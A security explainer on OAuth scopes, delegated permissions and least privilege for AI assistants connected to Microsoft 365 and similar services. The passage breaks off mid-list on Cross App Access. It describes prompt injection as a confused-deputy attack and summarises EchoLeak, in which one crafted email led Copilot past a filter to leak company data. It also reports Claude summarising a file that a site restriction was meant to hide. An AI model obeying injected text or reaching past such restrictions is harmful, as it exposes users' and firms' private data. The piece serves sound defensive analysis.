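# Delegated permissions and least privilege for AI agents connected to enterprise accounts

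## How an assistant gets into a company account

Companies now connect AI assistants to the services their staff use for email, shared files, chat and calendars. An assistant is an AI system that works at one person's request, usually through that person's account, and acts through tools such as a mail search or a send function. Agent is the broader term for any AI system that acts through tools. The software that links an assistant to a service is called a connector. For example, Anthropic runs a connector between its assistant Claude and Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of office services. The connector lets Claude search a person's Outlook mail, calendar and Teams chats, and any documents the person can open in SharePoint, where many companies keep their files. If the company turns on the write tools, Claude can also send mail, post messages and change files.

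Permission systems designed for ordinary software limit what an assistant can do in a company account. A payroll program does much the same thing every time it runs, so someone can work out in advance what permissions it needs. An assistant does something different for each request, and its next step depends partly on text it has just read. Two ideas from computer security, both older than the web, help explain why this difference matters.

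### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their example was the military need-to-know rule, under which even an officer with a high clearance sees only the papers that the officer's duties require. They argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege.

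The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its job requires. This is harder to apply to an assistant than to a payroll program because an assistant's job changes with each request. It might email a client at ten o'clock and handle an expenses query five minutes later. The privileges needed for a week of such requests far exceed those needed for any single one, and one of the main disagreements is whether to grant access for the week or for each request.

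Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is "complete mediation", which means that the system must check every access to every object. They add that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check (original page reproduced in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 slides for a university security course). OAuth, the standard through which most assistants get their access, relies partly on such a scheme.

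A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody leads into using it for the wrong party or purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of statistics on how people used the programming language, stored in its own directory, SYSX. To let it write that file, Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write any file in SYSX.

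The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and allowed the request, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. The underlying problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more. Hardy preferred a remedy called a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer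 would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the customer never had one.

The confused deputy problem has come back with AI agents. In their research review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the person who asks for something, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They also point out that outsiders can leave instructions in an inbox that an agent reads. A prompt injection is text in the material an agent is reading that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to do what a stranger's text says.

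The agent's case is harder than Tymshare's, though. The compiler could do harm only because it had its own authority in addition to the customer's. An assistant can do harm with its user's authority alone, because a user who can read private mail and write to anyone in the world already has the permissions needed to send that mail to anyone.

### OAuth, in order

Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to fetch data from another service had to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It gained access to far more than it needed, and the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she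 keeps on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she signs in at a server that the photo-sharing site trusts. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a credential that allows specific operations for a set period.

The 2012 standard is still in force. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is a draft successor that tightens the security rules and keeps the basic sequence. In Microsoft's implementation, Entra ID issues the tokens, and applications use them to reach mail, files and other data through the Microsoft Graph interface.

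The developer first registers the application with Entra, which creates a single master record, the application object, in the developer's own tenant. A tenant is one organisation's separate environment in a cloud service, with its own users, data and settings. When another organisation adopts the application, Entra creates a service principal in that organisation's tenant, a local entry that represents the application there and to which its permissions attach. In Microsoft's example, a company called Adatum builds a personnel application that two others, Contoso and Fabrikam, use. Each customer has its own service principal, with whatever permissions its own administrator granted. Anthropic's connector works the same way. According to Anthropic, when an administrator approves the connector, Entra creates a service principal in the customer's tenant without any exchange of secrets.

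Next, the application requests scopes, which are named permissions that each allow a class of operations. In Graph, the names combine a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. Mail.Read covers reading mail, and Files.Read.All covers reading files beyond those the user owns. OAuth has no list of scopes. Hardt and colleagues explain that each service defines its own, and the standard only carries the names back and forth. A company that wanted to give an assistant a scope for "mail about this one client" could do so only if Microsoft already offered one.

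Somebody then has to consent. The user sees a prompt listing the permissions the application requests and the name of its publisher, and accepts or declines. According to Microsoft, some of the more powerful permissions require consent from an administrator, who can also consent once for everyone in the organisation. A company's policy may prevent users from consenting themselves.

After consent, Entra issues the access token, which contains the approved scopes. Hardt and colleagues describe access tokens as short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks, and intend them to carry fewer privileges than the user has. With Anthropic's connector, they typically last between 60 and 90 minutes. The assistant keeps its access after that because a second credential, the refresh token, obtains new access tokens automatically. By default, the refresh token lapses only after 90 days without use,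 so an assistant connected in January and used every week will still be connected in December unless someone revokes the access.

Finally, the application calls the service with the token. In Anthropic's case, an on-behalf-of exchange first swaps the user's original token for one that Graph accepts. The service then makes two separate checks. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who uses another application to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file store. OneDrive checks that the application has the Files.Read scope for Alice and that Alice herself may read the file. If the file is in a colleague's drive and Alice may not read it, the request fails even though the application has the right scope. It also fails if the file is Alice's own but nobody has granted the application that scope.

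Of these checks, only the scope check relies on a remembered decision, the kind Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Someone chose the scope at the time of consent, perhaps months ago, and the token still carries it. The service looks up Alice's own rights when the call arrives.

### Delegated and application permissions

Alice's case involves a delegated permission, which lets an application act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. An application permission is granted to the application itself, which can use it without a signed-in user. Microsoft illustrates the difference with Files.Read.All, which exists in both forms. An application that holds the delegated form and acts for a user called Tom can read only the files Tom can already open, including those colleagues have shared with him. If it holds the application form, it can read every file in the organisation.

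Mail.Read also comes in two forms. The delegated form gives software access to one person's mailbox, while the application form covers all mailboxes and works with nobody signed in. Affinity, which makes software for managing business relationships, offers its enterprise customers a connection that uses the application form. The same form of Mail.Send allows the software to send mail as any user. In a firm of 2,000 people, Mail.Read can therefore mean access to one mailbox or 2,000, and an administrator has to check the permission's type to know which.

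Application permissions have stricter consent rules than delegated ones. Push Security, a security company, says that only an administrator can grant application permissions. Merill's *Mail.ReadBasic*, an entry in an online reference to Graph permissions, describes a narrower permission than Mail.Read that leaves out message bodies and attachments. Even this permission requires an administrator's consent when it covers all mailboxes, but not when it covers a single user's mailbox, unless the company has chosen to be stricter.

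Application permissions suit jobs such as backup, which don't run on behalf of a particular person. An assistant that acts for one person normally uses delegated permissions, and Anthropic's connector supports only these. Delegated permissions prevent the worst case, in which one employee's assistant reads the whole company's mail, but the assistant can still read everything that the employee can.

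### Priya's renewal email

An invented example shows what is left. Priya is an account manager. One of her clients has a contract coming up for renewal, and she asks her assistant to email the client a summary of where the renewal stands. The assistant has to find the recent messages about it, look up the current draft of the contract in SharePoint, write the summary and send it. Going by the permissions that Anthropic lists for each of its connector's tools, the task uses these four, all of them delegated:

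| Permission | What the task uses it for | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| User.Read | Signing Priya in | Reading the rest of her profile |
| Mail.Read | Finding the messages about the renewal | Reading every other message in her mailbox |
| Sites.Read.All | Finding the draft contract | Reading any SharePoint document that Priya can open |
| Mail.Send | Sending the summary to the client | Sending mail to anyone, on any subject, in Priya's name |

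Priya might prefer the more cautious approach of reviewing a draft and sending it herself. The assistant could then do without Mail.Send, but it would need Mail.ReadWrite to save the draft. Unlike Mail.Send, that permission would also let it change her other drafts and move her messages to Deleted Items.

Priya's mailbox also contains an email with the firm's walk-away price, the lowest figure at which it would still renew, and a note about a colleague's medical leave. Priya is allowed to read both. Suppose the assistant, trying to be thorough, tells the client that the firm has room on price, or that things have been slow because a colleague is off sick. Every permission check succeeds, because the connector has searched under Mail.Read and sent under Mail.Send, just as it would have for a good summary. Nobody has planted an instruction or stolen a token.

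Priya needs a limit on which facts reach which person, and neither Mail.Read nor Mail.Send lets her set one. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a similar idea, confinement, as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Full confinement would be no use to Priya, because she wants some of what the assistant reads to go to the client.

There are five main views about what should limit an assistant like Priya's. The simplest is that it should be able to reach exactly what she can reach, since the firm has already decided what she may see. Another is that an administrator should decide, for the whole organisation, which services assistants may use and what they may do there. Some security specialists would give the assistant its own account, with less access than a person has. Others would limit its authority to one task, so that it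 could read the renewal messages, write to this client and do nothing else. A fifth view, from the study of privacy, is that permissions cannot settle the question, because whether the walk-away price belongs in an email depends on who will read it and on the understanding under which Priya received it.

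## The view that an assistant should have exactly its user's access

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all design their workplace assistants to have the same access as the user. According to Anthropic's administrator guide, *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, Claude "mirrors each user's existing Microsoft 365 permissions". Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot "only accesses data that an individual user is authorized to access". OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT retrieves only what the connected account is already allowed to open.

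The case for building this way is good. Priya's firm has already decided, folder by folder and group by group, what she may open, and an assistant that inherits those decisions gives her nothing she couldn't find herself. If the legal team restricts a folder to six people, the restriction also applies to everyone else's assistants, with no extra configuration. When Priya changes teams and loses access to a site, her assistant loses it too. A separate set of rules for assistants would have to copy thousands of permissions, and somebody would have to keep them current. Wherever the rules were out of date, an assistant would either leak something or fail at a task its user was allowed to do.

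The basic promise also held in a test Microsoft ran in May 2026. Microsoft asked four assistants (Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini) to summarise a SharePoint file under different restrictions. None of them could read the file when the user had no access to it. Microsoft published the test to persuade customers that Copilot is safer than the other three assistants, so it had no reason to make the others look good.

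### The on-behalf-of flow

The assistant gets its user's access through the on-behalf-of flow, in which one service uses a person's sign-in to call another service for them. Claude doesn't connect to Microsoft Graph directly. A server that Anthropic runs sits between the two, and that server has to prove that it is acting for Priya. Microsoft sets out the general procedure and Anthropic describes its own version, which runs like this:

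1. Priya clicks "Connect" and signs in on Microsoft's own page.
2. Entra issues an access token addressed to the connector's server. This token identifies Priya, but it cannot fetch her mail, because it is good only at the connector's server.
3. Priya asks about the renewal. The connector's server sends her token to Entra, together with credentials that prove the server's own identity, and requests a second token for Graph. Entra checks both before issuing it.
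4. The server calls Graph with the second token. Graph returns the messages or documents to the server, which passes them to Claude.
5. When the access token expires, after an hour or so, the refresh token obtains another. Entra supplies a refresh token only to applications that request a scope called offline_access, as Anthropic's connector does.

Only the connector's server can use the Graph tokens. Neither Priya nor the Claude app on her computer ever holds one.

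Every request in the chain carries Priya's identity. According to Microsoft, roles such as administrator stay with the user and never pass to the application, so people can't use an application to reach things they otherwise couldn't. The flow works only for people, so software acting without a user can't get a Graph token this way. Claude can still use the connector when Priya is away, to run a task she scheduled earlier.

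How fast the assistant loses access depends on what the firm revokes. If the firm removes Priya from a SharePoint site, her assistant's next request for that site fails, because SharePoint checks her permissions on every request. Cutting off the connector itself can take longer, because a token that Entra has already issued may work until it expires. For a version of the connector that runs on the user's computer, Anthropic says that Graph rejects the token within minutes if continuous access evaluation is turned on. Otherwise, the token works until its one-hour lifetime ends.

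Neither step affects what Claude has already fetched. Anthropic keeps the results of connector searches in stored chats. If Priya shares a chat, her colleagues can't see the raw results, but they can see Claude's answer, including any facts it took from files they can't open. The files' permissions don't protect those facts once they are in the chat, just as they wouldn't if she had pasted them into an email.

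All of this assumes that the connector fetches data live. Some connectors instead copy files into the vendor's own index in advance to make searches faster. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025), an article on a specialist website, one such ChatGPT connector appeared to use application permissions, which work across the whole company. The vendor must then apply each user's limits correctly to the copied files. The article noted that this could go wrong because Microsoft doesn't require a person's sign-in name to match their email address, so the two companies' user records may not match. Microsoft adds that the copies reflect permissions as of the last update. Priya could lose access to a site on Monday and keep getting answers from it until the vendor's index is updated.

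### What the assistant can reach

For live access, the two checks that Alice's request had to pass combine into one rule, which Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes as an intersection. If *S* is everything the granted scopes cover and *U* is everything the user may reach, the assistant can reach only *S* ∩ *U*, the things in both.

Suppose Priya's firm has 400 SharePoint sites and she can open 60 of them.

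| Who connects | Sites the scope covers | Sites the person can open | Sites the assistant can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, with Sites.Read.All | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| A new colleague, with the same scope | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| Priya, after an administrator revokes the scope | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Priya, with a scope for 25 chosen sites, 10 of which she can open | 25 | 60 | 10 |

The last row isn't available for Claude. Microsoft has permissions that cover only selected sites, but Anthropic doesn't support them because the underlying SharePoint search runs across the whole tenant. OpenAI doesn't support them for live search either, but it offers a list of allowed sites that it enforces itself. The Sites.Read.All scope covers everything, so the intersection is whatever Priya can open. Microsoft says an administrator who approves such a scope is judging the application, not the people who will use it.

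The connector's other read permissions are similarly broad. Leaving aside those for signing in, Anthropic lists 24 of them. The main ones are these:

| Area | Main read permissions | What Claude can read for Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail.Read, Mail.Read.Shared | Her mailbox, and shared mailboxes she has rights to |
| Calendar | Calendars.Read, Calendars.Read.Shared | Her calendar, and those colleagues share with her |
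| Teams | Chat.Read, ChannelMessage.Read.All | Her chats, and messages in channels open to her |
| Meetings | OnlineMeetingTranscript.Read.All, OnlineMeetingRecording.Read.All | Transcripts and recordings open to her |
| Files | Files.Read.All, Sites.Read.All | Any document she can open in OneDrive or SharePoint, if Claude can read the format |
| Staff directory | User.ReadBasic.All | Basic profiles of everyone in the organisation |

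*Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, an April 2026 review from Office 365 IT Pros, describes a list of permissions that looks extensive enough at first glance to worry a security team. The reviewer was reassured because the permissions are delegated. In a few places, Claude can reach less than Priya can. For example, it can't read OneNote notebooks or search her archive mailbox.

### Device, network and content rules

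File permissions are only one of the limits on Priya's access. Many firms also set conditions for signing in, using an Entra feature called Conditional Access. A firm might require a second factor, a laptop that meets its security standards or a connection from the office network. Some of these rules work differently for Claude, because after Priya's first sign-in the requests come from Anthropic's servers rather than from her laptop.

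In Anthropic's tests, each of those requests reached Entra from Anthropic's network addresses, on behalf of a named user, with a record of the device the user originally connected from. Rules about which groups of staff may use the connector therefore work normally, and Entra can require a second factor when the user signs in to connect. But a rule about devices checks the recorded device, which may not be the one in use. If Priya connects from her work laptop on Monday and opens Claude on her home computer on Saturday, her requests still pass because the record still shows the laptop.

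Location rules cause the opposite problem. A firm that allows access only from its own network will block the connector for everyone, including Priya at her desk, because Anthropic's servers are never on that network. Rules that make people sign in again at set intervals also block it. Anthropic recommends exempting its network addresses from both kinds of rule, and warns that the exemption covers all connector activity by all of the firm's staff. Priya could then search SharePoint through Claude from a café abroad, even though Entra would block her from opening SharePoint directly. The promise of no new access covers which files she can reach, but not always where she can reach them from or on which machine.

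Sending the requests from the user's computer avoids most of this. Anthropic offers a local connector that does so for companies that run Claude's desktop app with another provider hosting the model. When the computer's operating system handles the sign-in, the tokens carry the device's identity, and Entra can apply device rules as usual.

Some rules about content don't carry over either. Many firms use data loss prevention (DLP) policies to stop sensitive material, such as bank details, from going where it shouldn't. Anthropic says that delegated permissions inherently respect these policies. In the May 2026 test, however, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all read a labelled file to which Microsoft had applied a DLP policy. The policy's stated purpose was to block Copilot, so the result means that a firm shouldn't expect a rule written for one assistant to bind another, but it doesn't show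 that DLP policies in general fail with other assistants.

Microsoft also tried a setting that restricts a site to chosen groups. When the user was outside those groups, ChatGPT and Gemini could not access the file, but Claude reported finding it and gave a rough summary based on search metadata, the descriptive details that a search returns with each result.

### When an administrator connects

An assistant with exactly its user's access is least restricted when the user has the most rights. In April 2026 a security practitioner reported to Anthropic that the connector reaches much more when an administrator signs in. According to the practitioner's public account, ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a SharePoint Administrator or Global Administrator who connects Claude can in most companies search every site and every employee's OneDrive. In the invented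 firm, an administrator's assistant would have the same scopes as Priya's but would search all 400 sites, while hers would search 60.

The finding doesn't extend to email. An Exchange Administrator can manage mailboxes but has no automatic right to read them, so Mail.Read still gives access only to the administrator's own mailbox. For Teams, ad-cloud-sec thought administrators probably had wider access to ordinary channels, but treated this as provisional.

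According to ad-cloud-sec's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that these accounts already have access to other people's data under Microsoft's rules, and that the connector merely reflects that access.

Microsoft's documentation partly supports the finding. Microsoft counts rights from an administrative role among the user's own rights, so a role can widen what a delegated permission reaches. But Microsoft also says that Global and SharePoint Administrators "don't have automatic access to all sites" or to everyone's OneDrive, although they can give themselves access to any of them. If so, the administrator's assistant would reach all 400 sites only after the administrator had gained access to each one. ad-cloud-sec argues that Graph honours administrators' override powers without this extra step, but the write-up includes no search results that would settle the matter. The documents do establish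 that an administrator's assistant can reach every site the administrator has already gained access to, which could be many after some years in the job.

The write-up has a second argument that doesn't depend on this point. Administrators curious about a colleague's files used to have to use administrative tools or start a formal search, and most never bothered. Now they can ask an assistant one question. Formal searches also leave a record of the case and the search terms, whereas a request through the connector looks like any employee's routine search. Anthropic says that Microsoft's audit log records the user, the operation and the file for each call, so an investigator could still find out who had read what, though the log wouldn't show why. Anthropic's reply to the practitioner was about permissions and doesn't answer this argument.

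The practical remedy is to keep privileged accounts off the connector, as ad-cloud-sec recommends. This should cause little disruption, since Microsoft already advises firms to reserve the Global Administrator role for emergencies. But it departs from the view, because those accounts would then have less access through Claude than they have directly. As of November 2026, Anthropic was still telling customers that users can't access other people's private files, without mentioning administrators.

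### Files shared too widely

Suppose Priya regularly uses 12 of her 60 sites. She has access to the other 48 through finished projects, groups she has forgotten joining and a few folders that somebody once opened to the whole company. One of those folders contains a salary spreadsheet that Priya doesn't know exists. When she asks her assistant what the firm usually pays account managers, the assistant finds the spreadsheet.

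ad-cloud-sec describes this kind of unused access as inert until AI search came along. That is a little too strong. SharePoint has its own search, which Claude's connector relies on, so Priya could have found the spreadsheet at any time by typing "salary". But she would have had to go looking in SharePoint for it. An assistant may search all 60 sites to answer a casual question, and she needn't know where the answer is likely to be.

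Defenders of the view say the fault lies with whoever shared the file. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* says Copilot "does not bypass security; it reflects it". Microsoft accordingly tells administrators preparing for Copilot to make sure every SharePoint site has an owner, clear out unused sites and look for content that too many people can open.

This is a fair point, since the spreadsheet was a problem before anyone installed an assistant. But it weakens the original argument that the firm had already decided what Priya may see, because nobody decided that she should see the salaries. Correcting the permissions is also difficult. Petri concedes that a company can't do it by hand in a large, long-established system, and suggests hiding the obvious high-risk areas from Copilot first.

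Microsoft has a setting for this, Restricted Content Discovery, which keeps a site's files out of search results without changing who may open them. Office 365 IT Pros found that it hid a site from Claude as well as from Copilot. In the May 2026 test, Microsoft found that it hid files the user hadn't worked with recently from all four assistants, but that recently used files still turned up. Priya has never opened the salary spreadsheet, so the setting would rightly hide it from her assistant. This is another case in which the firm is better off if the assistant can find less than its user may open.

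### Instructions from outsiders

An outsider with no access of their own may be able to exploit Priya's. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe it as a prompt injection that needed only one specially written email. The attacker didn't need an account at the company, and the recipient didn't need to click on anything. The attack got past several defences, including a Microsoft filter meant to catch malicious instructions, and could then send company data to the attacker.

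The flaw didn't require Copilot to have more access than its user. The intersection rule determines whether Priya may read a file, but it can't determine whether the request came from her or from a stranger's email.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls the Copilot attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. The risk arises when a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written and can send data out. Anyone can email Priya, so her assistant meets all three conditions once it can send mail.

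Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw, and matching the user's access limits the damage from such attacks. An attacker who took control of Priya's assistant could reach her mailbox and her 60 sites, but not the other 340. But the assistant needed only a few messages and one draft contract for the renewal email, and the attacker could reach everything else Priya can read. The firm gave her that much access partly because it trusts her not to act on a stranger's instructions, and EchoLeak is a reason not to trust her assistant in that way.

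## The view that administrators should decide for the whole organisation

On this view, an administrator should decide for everyone which assistants may connect to the firm's services and with which permissions. Priya can judge whether a colleague ought to see a contract, but she is much less able to judge an application that asks for Sites.Read.All. She would need to know what that permission covers, who runs the application, and what would happen to the firm's data if that company lost control of it. She also has little reason to find out, because she gets a useful tool straight away and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on the firm and its clients.

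Microsoft has been moving its customers toward administrator approval. *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* recommends that employees approve only applications from verified publishers, and only for permissions the firm has selected, with all other requests going to the security team. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring an administrator's approval, by default, before an outside application could read files and sites. It extended the default to mail and Teams that autumn, according to *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA is stricter, and its rule bars ordinary users from approving any outside application, according to Maester, a tool that checks Microsoft security settings.

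The new defaults don't affect existing approvals, so an employee who connected an application before the change can keep using it. An administrator who takes charge today may therefore inherit years of approvals that other people granted.

Okta, a company that manages staff sign-ins for other firms, argues that repeated consent prompts tire people, who then approve risky permissions without reading them (Okta, 2026). That is plausible, but Okta gives no measurements and sells a product that removes the prompts.

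### What the administrator's approval records

When somebody consents to delegated permissions, Entra stores a short record. According to Microsoft, it identifies the application, the service the application may call (such as Graph) and the scopes it may use there. The consentType field shows whom the consent covers. If Priya consents for herself, its value is Principal and the record includes her user ID. If an administrator consents for the whole tenant, the value is AllPrincipals and the user field is empty. The record has no field for a purpose or an end date.

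This record is also why later users see no prompt. Microsoft explains that at each new sign-in, Entra checks whether the user or an administrator has already consented to the permissions the application requests. An AllPrincipals record covers everyone in the organisation, so an employee who joins next year can connect without seeing the list of scopes. Users may see a prompt again if the application later requests a permission the administrator hasn't approved. Where employees can't consent themselves, the firm can let them send a request with a typed justification for an administrator to review.

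By default, tenant-wide consent lets every user in the organisation use the application. The administrator can restrict access to named people or groups by requiring user assignment.

Google Workspace has a more powerful arrangement called domain-wide delegation. A Workspace super administrator enters an application's ID and a list of scopes in Google's admin console. The application can then get a token to act as any user in the organisation, within those scopes, without that user signing in, agreeing or knowing about it. Each token carries one person's identity, as a delegated permission does in Microsoft's system, but the application chooses the person, so domain-wide delegation's reach is closer to that of an application permission.

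| Arrangement | Who agrees | Whose data the application can reach | Must that person sign in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent | The user | That user's | Yes |
| Admin consent to delegated permissions | An administrator, once | Anyone's who connects | Yes |
| Admin consent to application permissions | An administrator, once | Everyone's | No |
| Google's domain-wide delegation | A super administrator, once | Everyone's | No |

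Administrator approval can thus mean very different amounts of access. When an administrator approves Claude's connector for 2,000 people, Anthropic does not yet have access to any of their mailboxes. It gains access to each person's mailbox only when that person connects.

### One administrator and the Claude connector

Suppose Marta is the administrator at Priya's firm. An owner of the firm's Claude account has switched the connector on, and Marta now has to approve it in Entra. Anthropic lets her either connect her own account through Claude and tick a box that extends the consent to the whole organisation, or add the connector in Entra by hand. Adding it by hand is more work, but it doesn't leave a powerful administrator's account connected to Claude, which ad-cloud-sec warned about.

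Anthropic's instructions call for a Global Administrator to approve the connector, but Microsoft lets a Cloud Application Administrator or an AI Administrator approve any delegated permission. It reserves approval of application permissions in Graph for a Privileged Role Administrator. The connector uses only delegated permissions, so under Microsoft's rules a Cloud Application Administrator or an AI Administrator should be able to approve it.

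Marta wants to start with the account managers. She opens the connector's entry in Entra, sets "Assignment required?" to yes and adds their group. She then does the same for a second entry, because the connector is registered as two applications, a client and a server, and both need the restriction.

Next, Marta decides that Claude may draft emails but not send them, so she revokes the approved Mail.Send permission. If Claude tries to send a message for Priya, the attempt fails with an error. Marta's single decision applies to everyone in the organisation, as supporters of this view intend.

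Some months later the account managers report that Claude's Teams tools have stopped working properly. Anthropic has added a permission, Team.ReadBasic.All, that the firm never approved. Anthropic's remedy is to repeat the admin consent, but this grants the connector's full current set of permissions, including write permissions that an administrator had revoked. Mail.Send comes back along with the harmless permission Marta wanted. Anthropic's guide warns about this and advises administrators to revoke such permissions again.

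The problem comes partly from how Entra stores scopes. According to michev.info's *How to manage Entra ID delegate permissions for specific users*, an administrator can't add or remove a single scope on an existing record and has to replace the whole entry. The new entry lists the scopes the application requests, and the record doesn't show that Marta once removed one. She could avoid the reset by writing the new list herself through Graph, including Team.ReadBasic.All and omitting Mail.Send. Microsoft allows this but warns that permissions granted this way take effect immediately, with no confirmation screen.

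Even with Mail.Send restored, Claude can send mail only if the firm also allows the write tools in Claude's own settings, where each can be set to Blocked, Needs approval or Always allow. On or after 9 December, Anthropic plans to switch on any write tool that is still blocked only by default, for organisations that added the connector before 9 November 2026. Claude will ask the user before each use. Marta can keep a tool off by setting it to Blocked herself. But if she had relied on the default and repeated the consent to fix Teams, she would lose both safeguards against sending without having decided to remove either.

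### How much an administrator can find out

The case for central decisions depends on administrators being able to assess an application better than employees can. Microsoft sensibly advises administrators to check who publishes the application, compare its permissions with its features, and refuse it if a permission is unclear. For instance, an application for managing SharePoint sites might need to read every site, but it has no obvious need to read everyone's mail.

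Often the administrator can't make that comparison in advance. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of the permissions that outside applications request in Microsoft 365. In September 2025 they found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace, which publishes descriptions but not the full list of permissions. They therefore wrote a program that installed applications in a test tenant and recorded the permissions each received. They added data from two other Microsoft stores and their university's own tenant. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications.

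That number overstates the secrecy somewhat, because some of the missing applications request no permissions, and many others failed to install or required an extra registration step. But an administrator would run into the same obstacles. The researchers show the Wikipedia app in three places, and only the Teams version gives any information about permissions before installation.

They then used a language model to sort the 1,069 application descriptions into 24 groups by purpose, such as project management or desk booking. Within each group, they used three statistical methods to find applications whose permissions differed from those of their peers. They flagged the 139 applications (13%) that all three methods identified.

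To show which permissions made a flagged application odd, they gave each one a surprise score:

*S* = −log *p* / log *N*

*N* is the number of applications in the group and *p* is the share of them that request the permission. For a permission the application lacks, 1 − *p* replaces *p*. The desk-booking group has 59 applications. A permission that only one of them requests scores 1, and a permission that about half request scores roughly 0.17. Vacation Tracker, which manages staff leave, scored 1 for the right to change people's mailbox settings. It could also edit every calendar in the organisation.

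More alarmingly, the project management tool monday.com asked for permission to change how any user in the organisation proves their identity when signing in, and Officely, a desk-booking tool, could delete any chat message in the company.

The researchers inspected eight flagged applications by hand and concluded that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual cases support a count of only four. They judge two of the others appropriate because their permissions are limited to particular teams or chats. The method flagged these two because so few applications use such narrow permissions. Another application requests too little access to do its job, and the last has broad permissions that fit its purpose. The study also covers only what applications request and has no data on what they do with the access.

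Some of the study's warnings depend on whether an app holds the delegated or the application form of a permission, which Longo and colleagues don't always specify. Mindomo, a brainstorming tool, holds Files.ReadWrite.All, which they describe as access to every file in the organisation. That is right only if Mindomo holds the application form, and they don't say which form it has.

Comparing an application with its peers can also miss unnecessary access that is common among them. Two notification tools in the study, HubSpot and Applauz, could read Teams conversations, which sending notifications hardly seems to require. Both passed because many other notification tools requested the same permission. Likewise, if every workplace AI assistant requests access to all of a user's mail and files, that access will look normal.

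### The Salesloft Drift theft

Even after a well-judged approval, the vendor holds working credentials. In August 2025 a thief used such credentials against hundreds of companies that used Drift, an AI website chat tool owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. These companies had connected Drift to other services, mainly Salesforce, where many firms keep their client and sales records.

Salesloft says an intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. It says the intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers.

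According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

People at those organisations had approved a genuine product from a real company, and a careful administrator might well have done the same. Nobody had to click on a bad link or approve a fake application. Better consent decisions would have helped only by giving Drift less access, or none.

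The attacker also took tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Google, only accounts set up to work with Salesloft were exposed, and the attacker couldn't use the tokens to reach anyone else in the same organisations. With domain-wide delegation, a thief who stole the application's own key could have acted as any user in the organisation. The kind of approval an administrator grants can therefore matter more than which vendor they choose.

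Limits on how a token can be used help after it is stolen. *Secure by design* (Bradbury, 2026) describes a run of such incidents, without naming Drift, in which thieves took long-lived tokens from one application and reused them against dozens or hundreds of companies. Bradbury, Okta's security chief, credits network restrictions, among other controls, with helping to keep stolen tokens from working against Okta itself. Accepting a vendor's token only from the vendor's own addresses would make a copied token useless elsewhere, though it wouldn't stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's systems.

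### Cross App Access

Usually, each service keeps its own record of which employees have approved an assistant's access. Asana records who connected Claude to Asana, Figma keeps a separate record, and no administrator sees them all. Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth whose design Okta initially led, moves the approval decision to the company's identity provider, the system that already handles staff sign-ins.

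Suppose Priya's firm uses Okta for sign-ins and Asana to manage its projects. The connection would work like this:

1. Marta records in Okta that Claude may connect to Asana, which Okta calls a managed connection.
2. Priya signs in to Claude through Okta, which gives Claude a signed statement of who she is.
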